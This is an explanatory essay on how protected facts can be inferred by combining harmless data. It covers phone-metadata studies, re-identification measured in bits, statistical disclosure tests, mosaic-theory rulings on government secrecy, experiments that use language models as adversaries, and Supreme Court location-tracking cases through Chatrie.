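# Inferring protected facts from harmless data: the limits of restricting what AI models see

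## How harmless data adds up, and where a safeguard can act

Many safeguards protect information by keeping data away from people or machines. Hospitals strip names from records before sharing them, governments black out passages in the documents they release, and AI developers filter texts about dangerous subjects out of training data. Withholding the document that states a protected fact, such as a diagnosis or a military position, is not always enough, because an observer can sometimes work the fact out from data that nobody thought worth withholding.

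Telephone records show how harmless data can add up. A call log lists numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. *MetaPhone the sensitivity of telephone metadata* (Mutchler, 2014) describes a project in which 546 volunteers let an app copy these logs from their phones. One volunteer had long calls with cardiologists at a major medical centre, spoke briefly with a medical laboratory, received calls from a pharmacy, and made short calls to a hotline for people who use a heart rhythm monitor at home. Most of these calls reveal little on their own, and even the hotline calls, the most revealing, could have been made for a parent. Together they point to cardiac arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat, and the researchers corroborated the condition from public sources.

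### Four terms

Getting from the calls to the diagnosis took aggregation, which means combining items that reveal little alone but together reveal a protected fact. It also required knowing whose phone numbers had been called, so the researchers matched the 33,688 numbers in their logs against the public Yelp and Google Places directories and identified 6,107 of them (18%). The directories were their auxiliary information, meaning whatever the person or model drawing the inference already knows or can find elsewhere. Whoever is protecting a fact usually has no control over this information, just as a phone company that restricts access to its logs can't remove the listings on Yelp.

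States also lose control of protected facts this way. In March 2026 a French sailor recorded a jog on deck with Strava, a fitness app, using a public profile. *Strava fitness app reportedly reveals location of France aircraft carrier at sea* (De Ruiter, 2026) reports that the newspaper Le Monde found the run, which traced circles in open water northwest of Cyprus, and that satellite images showed the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle close by. France had been open about sending the ship to the eastern Mediterranean, but not about its exact position.

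Attribute inference means working out an unstated trait of a person, such as health or location, from other data. It often uses many pieces of data combined, but one can be enough. Mutchler's group guessed that each volunteer shared the religion of the religious organisation they phoned most. The guess was right for 11 of the 15 people whose Facebook profiles allowed a check, a precision (the share of guesses that are right) of 73% on a very small sample. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a survey of privacy risks from language models, distinguish inference from aggregation because deducing a city from one holiday photograph is different from collecting scattered remarks about a person from across the web.

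Re-identification means linking an unnamed record or account to the person it belongs to. One successful link exposes everything else in the record. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* describes the usual sequence: an observer knows that someone took part in a study, finds that person's row, and learns new health information from it.

### When withholding works

There is an exact way to state whether withholding has protected a fact. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed it in 1977, and the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) adopted it for US agencies to consider. A release discloses something about a person, on this definition, if it allows anyone to determine that thing more accurately than they could without the release. Applied to an input-side control, which is a limit on the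 data a person or model may see, the test is that withholding protects a fact only if

Pr(F | R, A) − Pr(F | A) ≤ δ

F is the protected fact, A is the auxiliary information, and R is the data the observer can still see after the withholding. Pr(F | A) is the probability that an observer who reasons well from A alone would assign to the truth about F, and Pr(F | R, A) is the probability the same observer would assign after also seeing R. δ is the largest gain that the keeper of the fact will tolerate.

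The formula does not include the withheld data. Deleting a name or a paragraph helps only to the extent that it lowers the first probability, however sensitive the deleted item looked. Because A appears on both sides, what the observer already knew does not count against the release.

An illustrative table in the committee's report sorts 575 benefit recipients in three counties by monthly income. Suppose an observer knows that a neighbour in County B is one of them, but has only the combined totals for the three counties. Since 335 of the 575 recipients have incomes above $2,000 a month, the observer puts the chance that the neighbour does at 58%. The county figures show that 230 of County B's 260 recipients are above $2,000, which raises the chance to 88%. The estimate rises by 30 percentage points even though the table contains no names or individual records.

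The committee did not think an agency should always forbid that. It warned that requiring zero risk would end a large proportion of all releases then being made, which is why the test uses δ rather than zero.

In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) later proved the stronger result that no useful release can keep the gain small against every possible A. In their example, the radio host Terry Gross's height is a secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An observer who knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can learn her height from the database, even if Gross is not in it. Someone who knows the same fact but doesn't have the database learns relatively little.

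The proof turns this story into a procedure. A useful release must tell its readers things they could not have predicted. Those unpredictable answers can be distilled into a string of nearly random bits, which serves as a key to encrypt the protected fact. The observer receives the encrypted text as auxiliary information. The text is unreadable on its own, but anyone who also has the release can rebuild the key and read the fact. Dwork and Naor concede that such an adversary is "arguably contrived", and they do not conclude that agencies should give up. But the proof does imply that a promise of protection is incomplete until it specifies what auxiliary information the observer is assumed to have.

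### Identity counted in bits

The difference between two probabilities is a poor measure of how much an observer has learned about someone's identity. If the observer's chance of naming the person behind a record rises from one in 340 million to one in a hundred, the difference is less than 0.01, even though the pool of candidates has shrunk from 340 million people to a hundred. Ratios capture this change better and are usually measured in bits. Each bit halves the number of people the record could describe. In the formula given by the digital-rights group EFF, a fact true of a share p of the population supplies −log₂ p bits, so a fact true of half the population supplies one bit and a fact true of a quarter supplies two.

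The National Association of Home Builders' *U.S. Population Growth Slows in 2025* (2026) gives the Census Bureau's latest estimate of the US population as 341,784,857. Singling out one resident therefore takes about 28.3 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of that number. Three ordinary items seem to supply more than enough. The table below adds up their bits twice, first assuming that people are spread evenly over all possible values, and then using the more realistic figures in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*.

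| Item | Possible values | Bits if evenly spread | Bits with realistic spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Date of birth | 36,500 (100 years of 365 days) | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| Five-digit postal (ZIP) code | 33,233 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| Total, if independent | about 2.4 billion combinations | 31.2 | 29.7 |

If residents are spread evenly across the possible combinations, a combination gives nearly three bits more information than is needed to single out one resident, because there are about seven combinations per resident. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, found a similar ratio in one voter list, with 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters.

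Real values give less information than this because people are unevenly distributed among them. A postal code would give 15.0 bits if every code had the same number of residents, but some are crowded and others nearly empty, so the average is 13.8. Individual codes vary widely around that average. In EFF's example, 90210 in Beverly Hills has 21,733 residents, while 40203 in Louisville has 452. Learning that someone lives in 40203 therefore gives 5.6 bits more than learning that they live in 90210.

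The items also overlap, and their bits add up only when the items are independent. A birthday (day and month) supplies 8.5 bits and a star sign 3.6, but someone who knows the birthday gains nothing from the star sign. Age and address overlap only partly. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found the largest concentrations of people of the same age in university towns and around a military base. A 21-year-old man in the postal code of Camp Pendleton, California, shared his sex, age and postal code with 4,099 others. Knowing his full date of birth would still leave roughly eleven candidates.

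Even with seven combinations per person, some people can share one by chance, just as children in a school class can share a birthday. *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* randomly assigns 9,330 residents of an imaginary postal code to 56,940 combinations of sex and birth date. In ten runs, between 84.3% and 85.7% of residents had a unique combination. For the real population in 2000, Golle estimated 63%. The sum in bits is best read as a warning that a set of items may identify people, but it can't be used to determine which people.

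### Redundant facts and cheap reasoning

Withholding can fail because the protected fact is redundant, meaning that the remaining data still determines it, wholly or nearly. For example, deleting star signs from a file achieves nothing if the file keeps the birthdays. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gives a less obvious example. One table puts the sales of the five companies in an industry at $200 million, and another puts the sales of the four companies in one branch of it at $150 million. Neither table lists the fifth company's sales, but anyone can subtract to get $50 million. A publisher can look for such relations before release and withhold more data to prevent the inference, though this leaves less data for users.

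It can also fail because reasoning that once took too much work now takes little. The data already contained the answer, and the labour of extracting it protected the fact. A private detective in 1980 could have traced every number on one phone bill, but not on a million of them. The final version of the phone study used inexpensive automated and manual methods on records from more than 800 volunteers, according to Stanford University's *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016).

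Language models have since made it cheaper to infer facts that no directory lookup would give. Mireshghallah and Li put the cost of gathering dispersed personal details with AI research tools at under $1 per task, with F1 scores above 0.94. (F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all targets correctly found, and its maximum is 1.) In their own example, OpenAI's Deep Research tool found the name of someone's cat, a common answer to security questions, in a comment in a web page's code. They also describe the April 2025 trend of uploading pictures of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the place correctly.

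Strictly speaking, reasoning that takes little effort always works on redundant data, so the distinction is about what had been protecting the fact. The formula above hides this distinction because it assumes an observer who reasons well without effort. Real observers have limited time and computing power. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* lists computing power and auxiliary information as separate resources of an attacker. As *Semantic alignment of the German Human Genome-Phenome Archive metadata model* explains, whether data counts as personal under European data protection law depends partly on the cost, time and technology that re-identification would require. So a release may be safe in practice in the year it is published and unsafe ten years later, even if none of its records change.

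### Where a control can act

Withholding data is only one way to intervene. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* mentions control over access to information, over its flow and over the purposes for which people use it. This section considers those three and a fourth that applies to AI models, control over the model's ability to draw the inference.

- An input-side control limits the data that a person or model may see, in training or in use. De-identification is an example: in the definition in NIST's *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, guidance from the US standards agency, it means removing the association between identifying data and the person concerned.
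- An output-side control limits what a system may release or answer, whatever data it has seen. A statistical office may hold every company's return and still leave blank any table cell that describes a single company, or it may use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the probability of a published result.
- A capability-side control limits what a model is able to do, or who may use a model that can do it. Mireshghallah and Li cite Sophon, a training method intended to stop others from adapting a model to tasks its developers want to rule out.
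- A use restriction is a legal or contractual limit on the purposes for which someone may use data or a model. The Census Bureau was already making such agreements with outside users of its detailed records in the 1970s.

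## Government secrecy and information that is harmless in pieces

A government that blacks out part of a document applies an input-side control to every outside reader, but its own releases can undo that control. In 1987 William Cockell sent a classified message to Colin Powell, then a White House security official. Reviewers later released it twice, with different passages blacked out. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) compares the two versions. One keeps a remark about restructuring Egypt's debt for American arms. The other removes the mention of Egypt but keeps a question about whether US aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. The Washington Post had reported in 1984 that Egypt had just let a nuclear-powered US Navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. A reader who combines that report with both versions can infer that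 officials were discussing whether debt relief might help get such ships through the canal.

American agencies have long argued that this risk entitles them to withhold items that are harmless on their own. Lawyers call the argument the mosaic theory: courts and officials should judge information by what its pieces reveal together. (Opponents of police location tracking later turned the same theory against the government.)

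### From a mosaic to a jigsaw

The image of the mosaic comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The plaintiffs, 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War, wanted to know whether the National Security Agency (NSA) had acquired their international communications. NSA computers had searched foreign traffic for names on watchlists, which at one time or another included about 1,200 Americans. The Secretary of Defense refused to confirm or deny any interception. He invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit to protect national security.

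The plaintiffs argued that a bare yes or no would not reveal which circuits the NSA monitored. The judges called this naive. They reasoned that a foreign government that had been in touch with several of the plaintiffs could work out which circuits were unsafe if it learned whose messages the NSA had acquired and whose it had missed. More generally, the court compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic out of thousands of innocuous-looking bits of information. It quoted a 1972 ruling by another appeals court, which said that judges are badly placed to tell which trivial item matters.

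The court read the secret affidavits, but it gave the Secretary "utmost deference" and required only a reasonable danger that the answer would expose military secrets. It also extended the privilege to SHAMROCK, a programme in which telegraph companies had given the NSA their international traffic. The trial judge, by contrast, had thought a yes or no answer about SHAMROCK would do no harm because congressional investigators had already revealed so much about it. Judge David Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, accused his colleagues of a "willing suspension of disbelief" for ignoring those disclosures.

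The judges were more skeptical of an inference that the plaintiffs proposed. The plaintiffs asked the court to presume that the NSA had intercepted the messages of anyone whose name was on a watchlist. The court refused, because many of the NSA's roughly 2,000 reports might concern messages that only mentioned a listed name. There is a reason to treat the two inferences differently, since the earlier one had to show a danger and this one would have helped to establish liability, but the plaintiffs were left with no way to prove their case.

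Two years later, the D.C. Circuit considered the argument in *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980), a case under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Morton Halperin had asked for the CIA's fee agreements with outside lawyers and for the lawyers' bills. The agency released the papers on unclassified work and its standard contract for classified work, but withheld the names and fees of lawyers in covert operations. It said that a hostile intelligence service could trace a named lawyer's contacts, and that an analyst could estimate the size of an operation from the size of a legal bill.

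The judges admitted that the case for hiding the fees was weaker than the case for hiding the names. They accepted it anyway, reasoning that a piece of intelligence, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, may help to place other pieces even when it looks unimportant. The CIA did not have to identify the other pieces. The court was to give the agency's statements "substantial weight", which meant not asking whether it agreed with them as long as they were plausible and reasonably detailed, and nothing in the record contradicted them or suggested bad faith.

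The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the jigsaw reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). John Sims, a lawyer, and Sidney Wolfe, a doctor, wanted the names of the people and institutions behind MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour that ran from 1953 to 1966. The CIA gave them the grant proposals and contracts, along with the names of the 59 institutions that had agreed to be identified. It withheld the names of the other 21 institutions and all 185 researchers. It argued that anyone familiar with the research could often work out a researcher's identity from the institution's name, which is plausible because there were only about two researchers per institution on average.

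The Court gave the CIA's director "great deference", reasoning that he knew "the whole picture" and judges did not. It added that even explaining why something must stay secret might reveal something useful to a foreign intelligence service. Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted the result but not the reasoning. He objected that the CIA had relied on its duty to protect "intelligence sources" and so had avoided the exemption for classified documents, under which courts must check that an agency classified its papers properly. The U.S. Department of Justice noted in its account of the case that the CIA had declassified the information years earlier.

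### The same argument about patients

Irwin Arieff, a reporter for Congressional Quarterly, asked the Navy for records of the prescription drugs it supplied to the medical office that treats members of Congress. The records listed drugs and amounts but did not name patients. The Navy refused, and in April 1982 a trial judge agreed, using the jigsaw comparison from *Halperin*. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982), the judge thought that learning of a particular prescription might be the "missing link" for someone who already knew fragments about a member's health.

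The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Arieff v. U.S. Department of the Navy* (1983), in an opinion by Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge. The court ordered the lists released unless the Navy could establish, when the case returned to the trial court, that they would reveal "the medical condition of a particular individual", in the words of the U.S. Department of Justice. A drug for one rare illness might meet that test if reporters had already noticed a member's symptoms, but a list of common antibiotics would not.

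*Arieff* and *Halperin* differ in the standard of proof. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 6*, a guide to the Act's privacy exemption, the D.C. Circuit requires a "substantial probability" that disclosure will lead to an invasion of privacy. In *Halperin*, which concerned a covert operation, a plausible account of how the pieces might fit together had been enough.

### Operation Mosaic

The FBI said it had tested whether outsiders could assemble secrets from released files. Judge Stephen Williams describes what is known of the test, named Operation Mosaic, in the D.C. Circuit's December 2019 opinion in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*. The FBI's director, William Webster, published an article about it in 1982. Webster wrote that requesters could combine innocuous FOIA releases with other released records, or with their own knowledge, to learn about sensitive sources or investigations.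 He thought the effect was perhaps greatest in organised crime and foreign counterintelligence work.

Williams does not say who combined the information, how many files they had, or how often they were right. The test is therefore evidence that such inferences are possible, but not of how common they are. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018), a summary of an earlier ruling in the case, describes Operation Mosaic as a "research and public relations effort" of the mid-to-late 1970s, which is another reason not to rely on it.

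An internal FBI search slip listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to a request from Ryan Shapiro, the researcher who brought the case, yet the bureau told him that no records met the request. It later explained that some of the files were unrelated and that it had destroyed others. The appeals court sent the case back because the FBI had not adequately supported either explanation. Shapiro could challenge the denial only because the FBI had given him the slip, which Williams thought it might have been entitled to withhold. By comparing an administrative record with an official denial, he had done in a small way what Webster warned of. Lawfare reported that Judge Randolph Moss had ruled in 2017 that the FBI could withhold such slips case by case where a savvy requester might build a mosaic from them.

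### Classifying a compilation

Agencies also use the theory before anyone requests a document, when they decide what to classify. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

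The practice predates the order. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), the Army refused to release ratings of its major combat units because the whole set could reveal the country's overall military capability. The D.C. Circuit allowed this even though the individual ratings were not necessarily classified. The plaintiff argued that people could get around the restriction, presumably by collecting the ratings a few at a time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court accepted the Army's assurance that it would quickly detect any such attempt.

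A compilation rule is easier to check than the jigsaw argument in *Halperin* because an official has to identify a set of items and the relationship they reveal. But the rule governs only the government's own copy, so it doesn't stop a private citizen from piecing together the same information in a library.

In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland said he had worked from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government replied that the article contained "restricted data", a category in the Atomic Energy Act that covers information on nuclear weapons regardless of who writes it down. It also argued that public material could become dangerous enough to suppress once someone had combined it. Judge Robert Warren found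 that some of the article's concepts were not public and barred publication in March 1979.

The two sides disputed whether Morland had repeated what any diligent reader could find or had added the connection that made the information valuable. The injunction held for about six months. Then a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether the government may suppress a synthesis of public facts. The magazine published the article that November.

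### Claims that nobody can refute

Few critics deny that harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when combined. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement about the world but observes that officials usually offer it as an argument. David Pozen calls the theory "essentially valid" in the abstract of his 2005 article, reposted in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*. He objects to how agencies have used it, especially after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argues that their claims are unfalsifiable, conflict with the text and purpose of FOIA, and are prone to abuse and overbreadth.

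*Halperin* shows why such claims are so hard to refute. To prove that disclosing a legal fee could not expose an operation, Halperin would have had to show that no adversary held the other pieces. He complained that the CIA was speculating and could not point to any past harm to its lawyers. The D.C. Circuit answered that any forecast of harm is somewhat speculative. It also cited a CIA official's testimony that a competent hostile service works "without drawing attention to itself", which would mean that the absence of known harm is no evidence of safety.

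The same logic leads to overreach, because almost any fact could be a piece of some mosaic. In *Sims* the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a CIA subscription to an obscure Eastern European technical journal.

The government replies that judges cannot know what an adversary already knows. A judge has one document and the parties' arguments, while the agency has at least an informed guess about what foreign services have collected, and listing the missing pieces in open court would reveal them. This is a serious point, but uncertainty about what the adversary knows can also favor release. A service that holds most of the pieces may already have worked out the secret, in which case releasing one more does little harm. The government's argument is a good reason for judges to examine the evidence in private, but it does little to justify taking the agency's word. Pozen's own remedy is closer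 judicial scrutiny.

### Measuring the cost of prevention

Rollings and Oard, of the University of Maryland, study the question experimentally. They divide information into a public set, which nobody can retract, and a review set, which officials are considering releasing. They use a model as the adversary to try to infer a secret from both sets. They then look for the item in the review set whose removal would prevent the inference.

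Their first version uses multi-step question answering, in which no single passage gives the answer. They took 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection built on Wikipedia, and treated each answer as a secret. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. The researchers used one of those two as the review set and treated the other nine paragraphs as public. The review paragraph usually had about four sentences. They blacked out each one in turn and checked whether the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

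| Model playing the adversary | Secrets inferred, of 4,000 | Stopped by removing one sentence | Not stopped by removing any one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever (built for this task) | 2,722 | 639 | 2,083 |
| GPT-4o | 2,370 | 990 | 1,380 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,935 | 1,032 | 903 |
| Older neural network | 1,697 | 261 | 1,436 |

For 77% of the secrets that Beam Retriever could infer, there was no single sentence whose removal would have prevented the inference. In some cases the public paragraphs were enough, or two sentences in the review paragraph each gave the clue. In others the model may have known the answer from its training, particularly GPT-4o and Llama, which had seen a great deal of Wikipedia. Removing a whole paragraph would presumably have protected more secrets, but it would also have withheld more information.

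Removing a sentence that contained the answer gave only 34% to 38% of the protection that the best single cuts could give. Cuts chosen to defeat one model also worked badly against others. Against Beam Retriever, cuts chosen for any other model stopped at most 285 of the 639 stoppable inferences. These results help measure the problem the government raised about unknown adversaries, since a reviewer who tests a release against one model learns rather little about what another could infer from it.

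The second version uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which labelled links join things such as people, films and prizes. Rollings and Oard hid 150 links as secrets, put a third of the rest in the review set and made the remainder public. Three models tried to rank each hidden link above 100 mostly false alternatives. All three succeeded on 21 secrets with the public graph alone, and none succeeded on another 46 even with the review set. Protecting another 35 would have required removing more than one link. For the remaining 48, removing a single link helped against at least one model.

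Even there, removing links helped only a little. The researchers scored a secret 1 if the model ranked it first, ½ if second, and ⅓ if third, then averaged the scores. The strongest model averaged 0.395, and removing the most revealing link for each secret lowered that by 0.012, or about 3%. Removals worked better when the secrets clustered around the same people or things, as real secrets often do. In that case, one removal helped with 72 of 150 secrets.

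Finding the right sentence to cut also takes a lot of work. Trying every sentence is practical for a paragraph but not for an archive, and the work grows much faster when a reviewer has to consider combinations of cuts, which is why the experiments tested only single cuts. GPT-4o could suggest a sentence with little effort, but its suggestion worked in only 54% of the cases where a single cut could help, no better than chance. Beam Retriever's suggestion worked in 94%. For graphs, Rollings and Oard saved time by training a model on only the kind of link that a secret involves. On a graph of 27,203 links, this reduced training from more than five days to about 21 minutes for each kind, with little loss of accuracy.

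They leave policymakers to decide how much risk is tolerable, given the drawbacks of keeping files closed. Review backlogs are already growing, and when reviewers lack the resources to check a file for mosaic risks, it stays closed even if everything in it is harmless.

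## Police location tracking: Jones, Carpenter and Chatrie

The D.C. Circuit accepted the mosaic argument from the CIA in 1980, and much the same argument in 2010 from Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner appealing a drug conviction. Police had tracked his car for 28 days, and he argued that the full record revealed far more about him than any one trip on a public road. Courts have disagreed ever since about how much location data police may collect before the Constitution restrains them. Most recently, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that constitutional limits apply to as little as two hours of a phone's location data.

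### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". The police generally need a warrant from a magistrate to do anything that legally counts as a "search". The magistrate must find probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the police will find evidence, and the warrant must describe the search specifically. If what the police do is not a search, they can do it without a warrant and without suspecting anyone.

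Early courts decided whether police had conducted a search by looking for a physical intrusion. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), police had recorded a man's calls at a phone booth. The Supreme Court held that police also conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society regards as reasonable.

The third-party doctrine limits that test. In two cases from the 1970s, *Miller* and *Smith*, the Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques they give a bank or the numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give this information to a company and take the risk that the company will share it. The call logs that revealed a volunteer's heart condition in Mutchler's phone study are records of this kind.

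Courts have traditionally applied these tests one step at a time. The law professor Orin Kerr calls this the sequential approach in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a judge considers the moving and the writing separately. Under this approach, if no single step is a search, the whole investigation isn't one either, however much the police learn by combining the steps. The mosaic theory rejects that inference. *A Shattered Looking Glass* defines it as the idea that people can reasonably expect privacy in certain quantities of information even if they have no such expectation in the parts.

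### From a beeper to 28 days of GPS

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, since anyone on the road could have seen where the car went. The defendant warned that such a ruling would let the police watch any citizen. The Court replied that different principles might apply if police ever adopted "dragnet-type" practices. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, the Court held that police conduct a search when they use a beeper to learn what is inside a private home.

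The investigators in Jones's case had a much better tool, a GPS device that reported a moving car's position every seven seconds, to within 50 to 100 feet. They obtained a warrant to put it on the Jeep he drove, but the warrant required them to install it in Washington within ten days, and they installed it in Maryland on the eleventh day. As Kerr recounts, the device produced more than 2,000 pages of data, which helped connect Jones to a house where police found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

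The D.C. Circuit reversed Jones's conviction in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Judge Douglas Ginsburg conceded that strangers could have seen each of Jones's trips, but he thought the chance of any stranger seeing all of them was "essentially nil". He also argued that the whole record reveals things the separate trips do not. A woman's visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about her on its own, but it reveals more if she visits a baby shop a few weeks later. The places a person never goes can also be informative. By Dalenius's test, the month of trips discloses a great deal even though each trip discloses little.

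Ginsburg took his precedent from freedom-of-information law. In 1989 the Supreme Court had let the FBI withhold "rap sheets", lists of a person's criminal convictions, although each conviction was already public in some courthouse. The Court saw a "vast difference" between scattered files and a computerised summary in one place. It had therefore already used aggregation to protect a private person, though from other members of the public rather than from the police.

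All nine justices agreed in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that the police had conducted a search, but they disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a majority of five that officers had trespassed on Jones's property by attaching the GPS device to the car. The majority therefore didn't need to consider how long the tracking lasted. Its reasoning offered little protection against tracking that doesn't require officers to attach anything, such as tracking through a suspect's own phone.

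Five justices were willing to go further. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, reasoned that society does not expect police to catalogue every movement of a car for weeks, at least when investigating ordinary crimes. He thought the Amendment still would not cover shorter monitoring on public streets. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who also joined Scalia's opinion, asked whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and habits "more or less at will".

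### Seven days of phone records

A majority of the Supreme Court accepted the aggregation argument in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies at Radio Shack stores had obtained cell-site records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. A phone company creates such a record each time a phone connects to one of its masts. A single record placed Carpenter only within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, but there were an average of 101 records a day.

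The Court held that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It noted that following someone for weeks used to be so expensive that police rarely did it, which protected people's privacy even where no rule did. With these records, officers could easily reconstruct anyone's past movements, even if they had not suspected the person at the time.

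*Carpenter* also refused to apply the third-party doctrine. The Court reasoned that location records were far more revealing than dialled numbers, and that people did not really "share" them, since they could hardly avoid creating them while carrying a phone. But it left open whether obtaining less than a week of records counts as a search. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) reports that lower courts then divided over whether to consider the collected data in aggregate at all.

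### How much data makes a mosaic?

Kerr had predicted trouble of this sort in 2012. His first complaint was that the judges who favoured aggregation used different tests. Ginsburg asked what a stranger could have seen, Alito asked what the public expects of police, and Sotomayor asked how easily the government could learn private matters. None of these tests is easy to apply. Alito's, for example, depends on public expectations, but most people know little about police methods. Kerr pointed out that a hit television drama about officers with high-tech tools could reduce everyone's rights by making such surveillance seem normal.

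Courts would also need a way to count the time. Alito thought that 28 days was "surely" too long, but he did not say where the line was. Kerr asked whether a device that switches on for one hour a day over four weeks counts as 28 days of monitoring or 28 hours. If the limit were seven days, police might track someone for five, drop the case, and track the same person for three more a few years later. Courts would have to decide whether to add those periods together, and whether to do the same if state and federal investigators each tracked someone for five days. In one heroin case, three conspirators shared three cars, and police had tracked one car for two months, another for a few days and the third for two days. It was unclear which tracking counted toward each person's mosaic.

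These puzzles matter because officers have to know the rule before they start, when they don't yet know what the data will show. Kerr complained that the theory's supporters had not solved the puzzles either. One group had written that answering such questions "is why we have judges". Kerr expected that police would have moved on to other technology by the time judges had answered them.

In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), Renée Hutchins, Tony Jebara, Sebastian Zimmeck and a fourth author used machine learning to look for the point at which a mosaic forms. Kerr criticised the paper. This kind of calculation is useful for showing how fast predictions improve as data accumulates, but the result depends on the algorithm and the auxiliary information. Two days of movements may be enough for someone who also has a list of home addresses. A court would have to keep revising the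 threshold as the tools improved, and would still have to decide how accurate a prediction the Constitution allows.

Kerr thought judges should take new technology into account. He recommended the method of *Katz*, which treated all bugging of a private call as a search, including the first few minutes. He thought courts should decide whether a whole type of police action is a search and leave the rest to legislatures, which can set arbitrary limits and amend them later.

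### Two hours around a robbery

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage indicated that he was talking on a phone as he approached, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to find the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google could do this because its Location History service logged the position of a user's phone about every two minutes, and more than 500 million people had turned it on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

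The search proceeded in three rounds:

- Google gave the police location data, without names, for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
- The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle, still without names.
- The police chose three of the nine, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential district right afterwards.

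Leaving out the names gave the other users limited protection. The tracks of three of the nine users led to homes, a school and a hospital, and a track that leads to a home can be enough to identify someone. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a separate opinion that the police had first asked for more data and account details for all 19 users. They narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

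Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a majority of five that the police had conducted a search. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result, but reasoned that the records were Chatrie's property because he could edit, export or delete them. Kagan found Location History more intrusive than the records in *Carpenter* in nearly every respect except the length of time covered. The last row of the table multiplies the daily averages by the periods.

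| | Cell-site records in *Carpenter* | Location History in *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
| Average location points a day | 101 | 720 |
| Precision | an area of ⅛ to 4 square miles | about 20 metres |
| Can estimate the floor of a building | no | yes |
| Period the Court ruled on | 7 days | 2 hours |
| Points in that period at the average rate | about 707 | about 60 |

The last row shows how much the comparison depends on the unit of measurement. The police took about a twelfth as many location points on Chatrie as a week of Carpenter's records would contain. But each point located Chatrie much more precisely, because a circle with a radius of 20 metres covers less than 1/250 of the smallest area in *Carpenter*.

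The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little, since a single stop at a doctor's office does not show the reason for the visit. The Supreme Court answered that even one trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer is private. Police could also aim a geofence at a gun show or a political rally to see who came. This part of the reasoning does not rely on aggregation, because the protected fact follows from a single item.

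Kagan answered more broadly that the Fourth Amendment has never required a search to collect a minimum amount of information. The police in *Katz* recorded only 18 minutes of conversation, and that was still a search. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has also searched the house. In *Chatrie*, the police could choose their two hours afterwards from a complete record, so she considered the time limit "more a practical benefit to the government" than a restraint on it.

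### The same puzzle, turned around

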